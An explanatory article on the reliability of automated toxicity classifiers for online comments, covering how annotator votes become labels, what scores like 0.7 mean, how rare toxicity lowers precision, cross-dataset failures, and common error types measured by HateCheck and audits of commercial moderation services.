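# How reliable automated toxicity classifiers are for online comments, and why degrees of toxicity are hard to label

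## What does a toxicity classifier do, and what does its score mean?

A toxicity classifier is a program that gives a piece of text, usually an online comment, a score or label for toxicity, which roughly means insults, abuse and harassment. News sites and forums use classifiers because people post more comments than moderators can read. Researchers use them to compare the tone of millions of posts, and AI companies use them to check what their chatbots write. To build one, engineers collect comments, pay people (called annotators) to judge them, and fit a machine-learning model to the judgements.

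Perspective API is the best known of these programs. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free web service. A site sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and, on request, scores for other traits such as insult, profanity and threat. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that over 1,000 partners have used it, in 18 languages and almost two billion times a day, and that the New York Times was able to triple the number of articles open to comments. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's head of engineering, Lucy Vasserman, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to measure toxic output from language models and to reduce harmful training data. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 research papers that use or study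 it.

The service stops on 31 December 2026. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to progress in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and rules out direct help with migration. The scores will remain in a decade of published findings and in an archive that Hartmann and colleagues have released, which has scores for 5.9 million snippets of text. Jigsaw retrained the model during that decade without a public change log.

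### What counts as toxic

Most of the field also uses Jigsaw's definition. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition depends on both the comment's manner and its effect on readers, and the effect is open to dispute. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Evidently, some readers leave because of toxic comments, while others stay for the conflict. The annotators also worked from looser wording. Their instructions, quoted in Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), ask for a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave",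 so rudeness alone is enough.

Hate speech, incivility and personal attacks all overlap with toxicity. Hate speech targets people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. "You moron" is toxic but isn't hate speech, while an argument for expelling a religious minority is hate speech even when politely worded. Political scientists use "incivility" for breaches of the norms of respectful debate, whether by politicians, broadcasters or commenters. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of civility in American news and found toxicity models inadequate for measuring incivility there. A personal attack is narrower than any of these because it needs a person as its target.

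Ordinary readers understand "toxic" more broadly than "offensive" or "hateful". In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked crowd workers, before a large survey, what they look for when deciding whether a post fits one of these three words. Each person was asked about only one word. Around 60% of those asked about "toxic" mentioned insults, a third mentioned attacks on identity, and 16% mentioned threats. About a tenth mentioned off-topic or unconstructive comments, which nobody mentioned for "hateful".

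### From votes to an action

Suppose someone writes under a news article: "Did you even read the report, you clown?" To create training data, Jigsaw showed comments like this to crowd workers who had first passed a test on sample comments. Rieder and Skop report that at least ten workers judged each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) lists the four answers they could choose from as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". If seven of ten annotators pick one of the two toxic answers for the clown remark, its vote share is 0.7.

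There is more than one way to turn the votes into a label. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017), the research from which Perspective grew, tried two on 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each of which ten annotators had judged for personal attacks. The first uses the majority's judgment, so the clown remark gets a label of 1, the same as a comment that all ten condemned. The second uses the share of annotators who saw an attack, so the clown remark gets 0.7. Models trained on vote shares performed better, even at predicting the majority's judgment. Jigsaw also used vote shares for Perspective. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that a comment that 6 of 10 annotators call toxic gets the label 0.6.

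Then comes the learning. The Wikipedia model broke each comment into fragments of one to five characters, so that "id1ot" still shares pieces with "idiot"; later versions of Perspective fed word meanings, coded as long lists of numbers, into a neural network. In either case the model puts out a number p for each comment, and training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty for missing the label y:

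penalty = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This penalty is smallest at p = 0.7 when the label is 0.7, and it keeps shrinking as p approaches 1 when the label is 1. Because the model gives similar scores to comments it represents similarly, training brings those scores near the average of the comments' labels. A new comment that resembles the clown remark will therefore score about 0.7.

To act on a score, a site has to pick a threshold, the value above which it treats a comment as toxic. The plugin that Coral Project wrote for its commenting software warns users and rejects comments that score above 0.8, unless the site changes the setting. The clown remark would be published at that threshold but rejected at 0.6. In Jigsaw's guidance, of which the software project ModsysML keeps a copy, a site with few moderators publishes everything below 0.9 and checks the rest by hand, while a large publisher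 might read every comment and look more closely at those between 0.3 and 0.7. Jigsaw also warned against leaving moderation entirely to the model, so Coral's default relies on the model more than Jigsaw advised.

### Counting the errors

Wulczyn and colleagues set a threshold of 0.425 for their personal-attack model and measured its errors on randomly chosen Wikipedia comments, of which 0.9% were attacks. Their rates, carried over to 100,000 comments, come to these counts:

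| | Attack, by majority of annotators | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 567 | 333 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 333 | 98,767 | 99,100 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all comments that are toxic (here, attacks), which is 900 in 100,000, or 0.9%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are attacks, 567 of 900, or 63%. Recall is the share of attacks that the model flags, which is also 567 of 900. The two figures match because the researchers chose a threshold that produces equal numbers of false alarms and misses, so the model flags as many comments as there are attacks. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the model flags, 333 of 99,100, or about 0.34%.

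Accuracy, the share of all comments that the model classifies correctly, is of little use here. The model's accuracy in this table is 99.3%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.1%.

The AUC (short for "area under the curve") measures a classifier's performance without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. On a mixture of random comments and comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, the best Wikipedia model reached 0.966 when it learned from vote shares, against 0.959 for the same design with majority labels. A model with an AUC close to 1 can still be wrong about more than a third of the comments it flags, because precision depends heavily on how common toxic comments are and the AUC does not. Among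 the comments by blocked users, 16.9% were attacks. At that prevalence, precision would be about 97% if recall and the false-positive rate stayed as they are in the table.

### What a score of 0.7 might mean

Published research variously interprets the same Perspective score as the share of people who would object to a comment, the model's confidence that the comment is toxic, or how toxic the comment is. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic, and *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) likewise takes 0.8 to mean that about 80% of users would. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of how readily language models produce offensive text, treats the score as the probability that a text is toxic. *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked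 by Language Toxicity on Twitter* (2024) takes a higher score to mean a more toxic text.

The first two differ because the models learned from different labels. A model that learned from vote shares predicts, as Wulczyn and colleagues put it, the fraction of annotators who would call the comment an attack. A model that learned from majority labels gives the probability that most of them would. If a hundred remarks like the one about the clown each got seven votes out of ten, the first kind of model should score them at 0.7, and the second should score them close to 1, because a majority called every one of them an attack.

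Even with vote-share labels, a score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree about the comment. Suppose ten comments use a slang word that is rare in the model's training data, and the model can't tell them apart. If all the annotators call seven of them toxic and none call the other three toxic, the average label is 0.7. The model then gives each comment a score of about 0.7, even though the annotators agreed on every one. The score combines disagreement among people with the model's own uncertainty, and nobody can separate the two from the number alone.

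A comment's vote share, the fraction of readers who call it toxic, does not measure severity. If every reader finds "What a silly article" mildly rude, its vote share is 1.0. If half the readers of "I know which train you take home" see a grave threat and half see small talk, its vote share is only 0.5, yet a moderator would want to see that comment first. The Civil Comments dataset contains about 1.8 million comments from a commenting platform that closed in 2017, with annotators' judgements of each. In the copy on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, one comment asks why it is acceptable "to smear an entire religion over these few idiots". Its toxicity value is 0.91 and its severe toxicity value is 0.05, so nearly all its annotators called it toxic but few called it very toxic. The annotators did record degrees, but the main label counts "Toxic" and "Very Toxic" as the same vote. Vote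 share is still easy to mistake for severity. The corpus provider Sketch Engine correctly defines the label as a fraction of annotators on its *Toxicity Corpus* page, but then tells users that the higher the percentage, the more toxic the comment.

Jigsaw officially interpreted the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, and Rieder and Skop note that this excludes severity. Hartmann and colleagues go further and deny that the score corresponds to severity, prevalence or agreement among annotators, because of how it was calibrated. Calibration adjusts the raw outputs, without changing their order, to match observed frequencies. *RealToxicityPrompts* treats the score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the calibration data was half toxic and half non-toxic. Both accounts can be right, in which case a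 score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity, or odds of 7 to 3, on a site where half the comments are toxic. If only 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 5, or a 17% chance.

Kumar and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with people's judgments. Their 17,280 participants rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", with five people rating each comment. Participants judged 51% of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or more to be toxic, and only 37% of those it scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Some of the gap between the scores and these percentages may reflect severity: a comment counted as toxic only if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic", so one that all five people found slightly toxic counted as harmless. Some of the gap is classifier error, as when Perspective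 gave "Holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83 although no participant found it at all toxic. Higher scores did generally go with higher ratings, which supports using the score to rank comments. The results give much less support to reading a score of 0.7 as meaning that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic.

### The other systems

Detoxify, which anyone can download and run, is the most used open alternative to Perspective. It was trained on data from three public competitions organised by Jigsaw. One used Civil Comments, one was a multilingual task, and one used the Wikipedia toxicity dataset, which contains about 160,000 discussion-page comments that Jigsaw says some 5,000 crowd workers rated. Detoxify's scores therefore reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* reports a correlation of 0.85 between Detoxify and Perspective scores on a sample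 of tweets, but the two models have so much shared background that their agreement can hardly count as independent confirmation.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free web service like Perspective, scores text in thirteen fixed categories of harm but gives no overall toxicity score. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* therefore compared each text's highest category score with Perspective's score, and reports a lower correlation of 0.72.

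The newest approach lets the operator define toxicity. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that judge a text against a written policy, which the operator supplies along with the text. General-purpose language models can do the same, and on the support forum of Discourse, a maker of forum software, Perspective users who need a replacement are advised to use one. *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a comparison of Reddit discussions across topics and languages, used GPT-4 to label a comment toxic if it was hate speech, offensive or abusive language, cyberbullying, cyberaggression or propaganda. Jigsaw's definition doesn't cover propaganda, so a polite piece of propaganda would be toxic under the paper's definition but not under Jigsaw's. GPT-4 also answered only "toxic" or "non-toxic", without a score to which a threshold could be applied.

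## How accurate are toxicity classifiers on ordinary comments?

Toxicity classifiers can get near-perfect benchmark scores and still make many mistakes on ordinary comments. In 2018 Jigsaw ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, in which teams predicted six labels, including "toxic", for comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The winners reached an average AUC of 0.9885. But toxic comments are far rarer in most discussions than in the datasets researchers use to test models, and the test comments usually come from the same source as the training comments. A model with an excellent benchmark score may flag more harmless comments than toxic ones when it is run on a random sample or on comments from an unfamiliar source.

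### The Wikipedia study

Wulczyn and colleagues, whose personal-attack models came a year before the competition, measured both the models' benchmark score and their errors on ordinary comments. They drew on 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015. In a random sample of 37,611, only 0.9% were attacks, which left few examples for training a model, so they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block. Attacks made up 16.9% of these and 11.7% of the combined 115,737 comments. The 4,053 annotators had to pass a ten-question test before starting and answered more test questions as they worked.

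The researchers trained eight models. Half used logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for every fragment of text, and half used a small neural network. They trained each type on either whole words or short runs of characters, and on either majority labels or vote shares. Majority labels don't show which of two attacks drew more votes. Models trained on vote shares did better in all four comparisons. Using vote shares added less than 0.01 to the AUC but much more to the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rank orders match (1 is a perfect match). For the best model, the correlation between its scores and the annotators' vote shares rose from 0.59 to 0.68.

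An AUC of 0.97 is hard to judge without knowing how well people would do at the same task. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore collected twenty votes on each of 8,000 comments, half from the random sample and half from blocked users. Ten votes, picked at random, set the correct answer. The average of between one and ten of the remaining votes served as a rival to the model's score. The researchers repeated the draw 25 times and averaged the results:

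| Who predicts | AUC | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 annotator | 0.885 | 0.536 |
| 3 annotators | 0.955 | 0.648 |
| 5 annotators | 0.971 | 0.683 |
| 7 annotators | 0.978 | 0.699 |
| 10 annotators | 0.985 | 0.711 |
| Model | 0.972 | 0.660 |

The model does about as well as five annotators on AUC and lands between three and five on the Spearman correlation. Wulczyn and colleagues conclude that it is as good as three annotators, which is fair, though the comparison slightly favours the model. A single annotator can only answer yes or no, so many attacks tie with harmless comments, and the AUC counts each tie as half a mistake. The model's scores are finely graded and hardly ever tie. Half of the comments came from blocked users, so this isn't a test on ordinary comments. Even ten annotators reach a correlation of only 0.71 with ten others, because people disagree about many comments.

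### What rarity does to precision

False alarms come from harmless comments, and on most sites nearly all comments are harmless. If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

At the threshold that Wulczyn and colleagues chose, more than a third of the flags on ordinary Wikipedia comments are wrong, although the model flags only 0.34% of harmless comments. The table below keeps this false-positive rate and the recall of 0.63 fixed and changes only the prevalence:

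| Prevalence | Attacks caught, per million comments | Attacks missed | Harmless comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,150 | 1,850 | 3,383 | 0.48 |
| 0.9% | 5,670 | 3,330 | 3,369 | 0.63 |
| 11.7% | 73,710 | 43,290 | 3,002 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 315,000 | 185,000 | 1,700 | 0.99 |

At 11.7%, the prevalence in the combined Wikipedia collection, precision would be 0.96. Someone who tested the model only on that collection would expect one in 25 flags to be a false alarm, but on ordinary comments more than one in three would be. The F1 score, a common benchmark measure that is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would fall from 0.76 to 0.63. The table holds the model's error rates fixed to show the effect of prevalence alone. In practice the error rates change too, because a blocked user's comments differ from a random person's in more than the number of attacks.

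The AUC, which ignores prevalence, gives no warning of this. At the Kaggle winners' 0.9885, a random harmless comment outscores a random toxic one 1.15% of the time. That sounds negligible. Among a million ordinary Wikipedia comments, however, it would put an average of about 11,400 harmless comments above each attack, which is more than the 9,000 attacks in total. (The average is much worse than the typical case if a few attacks have very low scores.)

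False alarms can also distort research findings. Wulczyn and colleagues ran their model over 2.2 million comments from 2015 and found that 11.3% of the comments it flagged led to a warning or a block within a week. Since only 63% of flagged comments are real attacks, they estimated that 17.9% of the real attacks led to a warning or a block. This correction is right only if none of the harmless flagged comments did.

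Many benchmarks contain a much larger share of toxic comments than Wikipedia's 11.7%. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used sixteen hate speech datasets in four languages, in which the share of hateful posts ranged from 6% to 83%. They also had language models label a large crawl of forum and discussion pages, and the models labeled more than 97% of the texts neutral. The share also depends on what counts as toxic. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) counts only hate speech as toxic in HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, and reports that 30.9% of the test posts are toxic. Dang and colleagues also count offensive posts and report 59%.

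Researchers who check a classifier by hand often introduce the same problem. For *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025), two annotators reviewed 500 posts, half toxic and half non-toxic, and agreed with Perspective on 89.7% and 92.8% of them. Suppose that Perspective flags 5% of all posts, and that the annotators would overrule it on a tenth of both the flagged and the unflagged posts. The toxic posts it caught would then make up 4.5% of all posts and the toxic posts it missed would make up 9.5%, so it would have missed about two thirds of the toxic posts despite 90% agreement.

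### A day of Twitter

The best evidence on ordinary posts concerns hate speech on Twitter. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) randomly sampled all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. A tweet was hateful if it attacked people for a characteristic such as race, gender or political allegiance, and offensive if it was merely insulting or profane. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful.

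The researchers tested the most downloaded open hate speech models for each language, two small language models, and Perspective's score for identity attacks, which comes closest to hate speech. Their measure was average precision. To compute it, sort the tweets by score, note the precision of the list so far each time another hateful tweet appears, and average these figures. Across all the models, languages and countries, average precision was 9.4%. The same models reached 40% on existing research datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a collection of test sentences that probe known weaknesses of hate speech detectors. Perspective, usually the best of them, had these results:

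| Language | Research datasets | HateCheck | A day of Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |

Average precision falls when hateful posts are rarer, so these figures don't mean that the models rank tweets four times worse than benchmark posts. Sorting posts at random would score about 30% on a dataset with 30% hateful posts, but only 0.7% on the day of Twitter posts. The models' 9.4% is far better than chance, but most of the posts they flagged for a moderator would still not be hateful. No threshold gave the best model both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

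Many of the false alarms were offensive tweets, which made up about a third of the fifty highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Offensive tweets outnumber hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French, where Perspective did best, and by 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Most of them would count as toxic under Jigsaw's definition, so Perspective would probably do better at detecting toxicity in the same day's tweets than it did at detecting hate speech. It might still not do well, since participants in Kumar and colleagues' study judged only about half of its highest-scoring comments to be toxic.

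The samples contain few hateful tweets (around 80 for English), so the figure for any one language is rough, and a single day on one platform may not be typical. A larger follow-up, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), extended the annotation to 540,000 tweets and used Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, under which 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Again, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1, a recent large language model, had the same trade-off.

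The ranking was much better than this suggests, since about half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, roughly 1,450 of the hateful tweets would be among the 32,000 with the highest scores. A team could find about half of the hate speech by reading those 32,000 tweets, but if a program deleted them all, more than 95% of the deletions would be mistakes.

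### Models on unfamiliar data

The rarity of toxic posts explains low precision, but not why a model that catches most toxic posts in one dataset misses them in another. The content of the training data seems to be part of the reason. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues found that detection worked better in languages and countries where the groups targeted in research datasets more closely matched those targeted in real hate speech (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance. These results are suggestive rather than conclusive because the study compared only twelve languages and countries.

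Tests of one model on several datasets point the same way. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, ran four ready-made detectors on four hate speech benchmarks and report these F1 scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Detoxify | LFTW-RoBERTa | Cardiff-RoBERTa | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBenchSet (text by language models) | 75.4 | 79.4 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| HateXplain (Twitter, Gab) | 63.5 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
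| Davidson (Twitter) | 73.6 | 82.3 | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (YouTube, Twitter, Reddit) | 71.8 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 55.5 |

Llama Guard 3 comes first on HateBenchSet and last on Measuring Hate Speech, and Detoxify does the reverse. Differences in prevalence may explain some of the variation down each column, but not the changes in order, because all four detectors are tested on the same posts within a row. A buyer who chose a detector by its score on one benchmark could easily end up with the worst of the four. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this with 67,000 training texts about 34 identity groups, written by language models in the voices of many different characters. A mid-sized model trained on these texts averaged 77.5 over the four benchmarks. That is a good result for a model trained only on synthetic text, but Cardiff-RoBERTa's scores in the table average 78.5.

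In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained mBERT, a small multilingual language model, on OLID, a dataset of English posts labeled offensive or inoffensive. They then tested it on another dataset, MLMA, without further training. The model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive posts, was 0.795 on OLID's own test set and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA. Since 88% of those MLMA posts are offensive, a program that called every post offensive would have scored 0.47.

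Macro-F1 dropped by 0.364 between the two English datasets, and changing the language lowered it less, by a further 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic. Ren and colleagues attribute the first drop mainly to a difference in what the labels mean. OLID's labels concentrate on insults and profanity. MLMA's creators searched for posts that mention particular groups, and its labels cover a lot of indirect discrimination that contains no swear words. The researchers also widened the gap by counting every MLMA post as offensive unless its only label was "normal".

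More training helped only partly. Training the model on 500 English posts from MLMA raised its macro-F1 on that dataset to 0.510, but its OLID score fell to an average of 0.435, ranging from 0.25 to 0.69 across three runs. Training on a mixture of both datasets kept the OLID score at 0.75 or above and brought the English MLMA score to between 0.51 and 0.54. If two datasets label similar posts by different rules, one model can't match both sets of labels, however many examples it is trained on.

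A model does much better when its training data includes examples from the dataset it is tested on. Dang and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, first on seven of their sixteen datasets and then on all sixteen. Its macro-F1 rose from 49.4% to 91.4% on the Davidson dataset, and from 71.6% to 81.5% on average over all the test sets. A new site might get a score closer to the 49.4% than to the 91.4%, which is the sort of figure that benchmarks report.

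A classifier's accuracy can drop sharply from one dataset to another, even when both use the same language and the same broad idea of toxicity. In *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), Portuguese models trained on general social media posts detected almost none of the toxicity in a dataset about minorities, where the hostility is more often implicit. Hartmann and colleagues cite a similar failure of Perspective, which Gervais and colleagues tested on tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective's F1 score against human judgements of incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Researchers have often used Perspective's toxicity score to measure incivility, although the two concepts differ.

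*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta, suggests how much it helps to have training data from the same dataset as the test comments. For 16 languages, the researchers compared classifiers that read the original text but were trained on a different dataset with English classifiers that read a machine translation. Translating first gave a higher AUC in 13 languages, even though translation loses slang and slurs. In seven languages, they also tested a classifier trained on the same dataset as the test comments, and translating first beat it in only three. The comparison somewhat favors translation, because the researchers used the best of many combinations of translator and classifier.

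Most sites have no labelled comments of their own, so they can't know in advance which of these results applies to them. They can find out by labelling a random sample, but attacks are so rare that the sample has to be large, which makes it expensive to label. At Wikipedia's prevalence, a sample of 1,000 comments would contain about nine attacks, far too few to estimate recall.

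## Which kinds of comment do they misjudge?

Toxicity classifiers often go wrong when a comment's wording and its meaning point in different directions. Harmless comments that contain abusive words cause false alarms, and the models miss hostile comments made up of polite words. These invented examples show some common kinds:

| Error | Example | What a reader understands |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: friendly swearing | "You lucky bastard, congratulations on the new job!" | The swearing is affectionate |
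| False alarm: quoted abuse | "My old boss used to call me a useless idiot." | The writer was the one insulted |
| False alarm: condemning hate | "Nobody should have to hear that immigrants are stupid." | The writer rejects the insult |
| Miss: sarcasm | "Brilliant plan. Did it take you all morning?" | The praise is mockery |
| Miss: insinuation | "Funny how money only goes missing on her shifts." | The writer is accusing her of theft |
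| Miss: condescension | "Leave the statistics to the grown-ups, dear." | The writer is treating an adult as a child |
| Miss: background knowledge | "You'd have made a fine captain for the Titanic." | The ship sank |

Disguised spelling can lower scores too.

### What models learn from words

During training, a model learns which words go with toxic labels. The simplest models, such as Wulczyn and colleagues' logistic regression, turn the sum of the words' weights into a score:

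p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ + w₂ + …))

Here b is a starting value, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of the words in the comment. Suppose b is −3, "idiot" has a weight of 4, and the other words have weights close to 0. Then "You are an idiot" and "You are not an idiot" both score 0.73. The word "not" has little weight because it appears in all sorts of comments, and in a model like this it can't cancel the weight of the word it negates.

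Classifiers can also treat harmless words as signs of toxicity. In *Can We Achieve More with Less?* (2020), a study of ways to enlarge training datasets, one logistic regression model gave "you" the same low weight as two severe insults, probably because "you" so often appears in the same sentence as an insult.

Neural networks use word order and can learn that "not" changes the meaning of what follows, but they need examples of this. If 98 of every 100 training comments containing "idiot" are toxic, a model that ignores the rest of the comment is wrong about only two, so learning to use the other words would barely improve its accuracy. *ToxCCIn* (2021) describes a network that treated the last two letters of the misspelt word "magnificient" as toxic, with a score of 0.979, perhaps because "ignorant" and "arrogant" end the same way.

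The way researchers collect comments makes this worse. Toxic comments are rare, so many teams search for posts that contain words from a list. The Davidson dataset, for example, contains 24,783 tweets that its creators found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hateful language. Annotators labelled 77% of them offensive, 6% hate speech and only 17% neither. Such a search picks up insults without the listed words only by chance. Models therefore have few of these insults to learn from, and a test set from the same search has too few to show clearly that models miss them.

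### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to test for these confusions. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They then wrote 29 tests, each using short English cases to check one skill. Eighteen tests contain hateful cases, and the other eleven contain harmless cases that resemble hateful ones as closely as possible, such as "I love immigrants" to match "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and others built from the same template, which left 3,728 cases. They wrote no tests for humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

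They tried the test on four models. Two were versions of BERT trained on different collections of tweets, Davidson's and one by Founta and colleagues. The third was Perspective's score for identity attacks, as it stood in December 2020, with a threshold of 0.5. These are the percentages of cases that the three models classified correctly in some of the tests:

| Test | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
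|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 |
| Implicit derogation | hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
| Swearing without hate | harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Abuse of objects, such as cauliflower | harmless | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 |
| Negated hate ("No immigrant deserves to die") | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
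| Condemnation that refers to hate | harmless | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 |

Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It labelled more than four in five condemnations of hate as hateful, so a site that relied on it would have silenced many people objecting to abuse. The models also did badly on reclaimed slurs. The fourth model, a commercial product called SiftNinja, made the opposite mistake and detected only 9% of the hateful cases.

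Toxicity classifiers can still give friendly swearing a high score, despite the good results on swearing. HateCheck counts only attacks on protected groups as hateful, so a curse about lost keys, which mentions no group, doesn't qualify. Perspective's toxicity score covers rudeness of any kind, and it was high for "Holy shit, you are perfect!"

Tonneau and colleagues reported an average precision of 95.1% for Perspective on the English HateCheck sentences. A model can achieve a high average precision and still score many harmless sentences above 0.5, because the measure depends only on how the model ranks the sentences. Even a random order would reach about 69%, because 69% of the sentences are hateful.

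HateCheck is better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how much they matter. Its sentences average nine words, most come from templates, and the researchers chose how many cases each test has. A model that fails nearly all the negation cases may make few such mistakes on a real site if people rarely write that way. Röttger and colleagues point out that a high score on a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

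### Sorting the mistakes

Another approach is to run a classifier on existing comments and read through its mistakes. Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) did this in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, using the 223,549 Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's Kaggle competition and the Davidson tweets. They trained six kinds of model, from logistic regression to several neural networks, and then another model that learned which of them to rely on for each comment. They expected the remaining mistakes to be ones that all the approaches shared. On Wikipedia, the combination reached a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.88, averaged over the six labels. Its F1 score was 0.791, barely better than the best single model's 0.783, so the different designs evidently shared many weaknesses.

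The researchers name missing context and inconsistent labels among the main remaining problems. They also point to slang that is absent from the training data, insults made up of several ordinary words, and comments of more than 50 words, where a model can fail to retain an early phrase that makes the rest toxic. Newer models handle long texts better. However, Hartmann and colleagues note in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective reads only the first 501 characters, so an insult at the end of a long comment has no effect on the score.

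When labels are inconsistent, some of a model's apparent errors are actually annotators' mistakes. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023), which tested ChatGPT on comments by software developers, attributes 46 of the disagreements between ChatGPT and the labels to labeling mistakes.

The most detailed comparison of commercial services is an audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*. Between March and August 2024 they sent more than five million queries to services run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. Three of their four datasets were Civil Comments, where most abuse is explicit; SBIC, a collection of real posts with many implied stereotypes; and ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements about groups, worded to avoid obvious signs of hate. The services missed these shares of the toxic texts:

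| Service | Civil Comments | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 25% | 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 22% | 36% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 28% | 42% | 64% |
| OpenAI moderation | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Perspective | 21% | 55% | 75% |

(The audit prints 33% for OpenAI on ToxiGen, but the accuracy and false-positive rate it reports for the same test imply 54%.)

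All five services missed far more of the implicit hostility than of the explicit abuse. Google had low miss rates, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless texts from Civil Comments, so its low rates are not a sign of quality. The gap between the datasets could be smaller on a real site, because the researchers kept only the Civil Comments and ToxiGen texts that all the annotators agreed on, and explicit insults that everyone agrees on are easy to detect.

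The threshold also explains some of the misses. Perspective missed three quarters of the toxic ToxiGen statements but flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. It missed more toxic statements than Amazon did, even though its higher AUC (0.83 against 0.79) means it was better at ranking toxic statements above harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many of the statements it missed, but would also have flagged more harmless ones.

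Two of the researchers classified the causes of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses from ToxiGen and the audit's fourth dataset, HateXplain. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each word adds to the score by hiding parts of the text in turn. Depending on the service, factual statements that mention a group made up 9% to 35% of the false alarms, speech that condemns hate 6% to 9%, and swearing 2% to 6%. Identity terms were another frequent cause.

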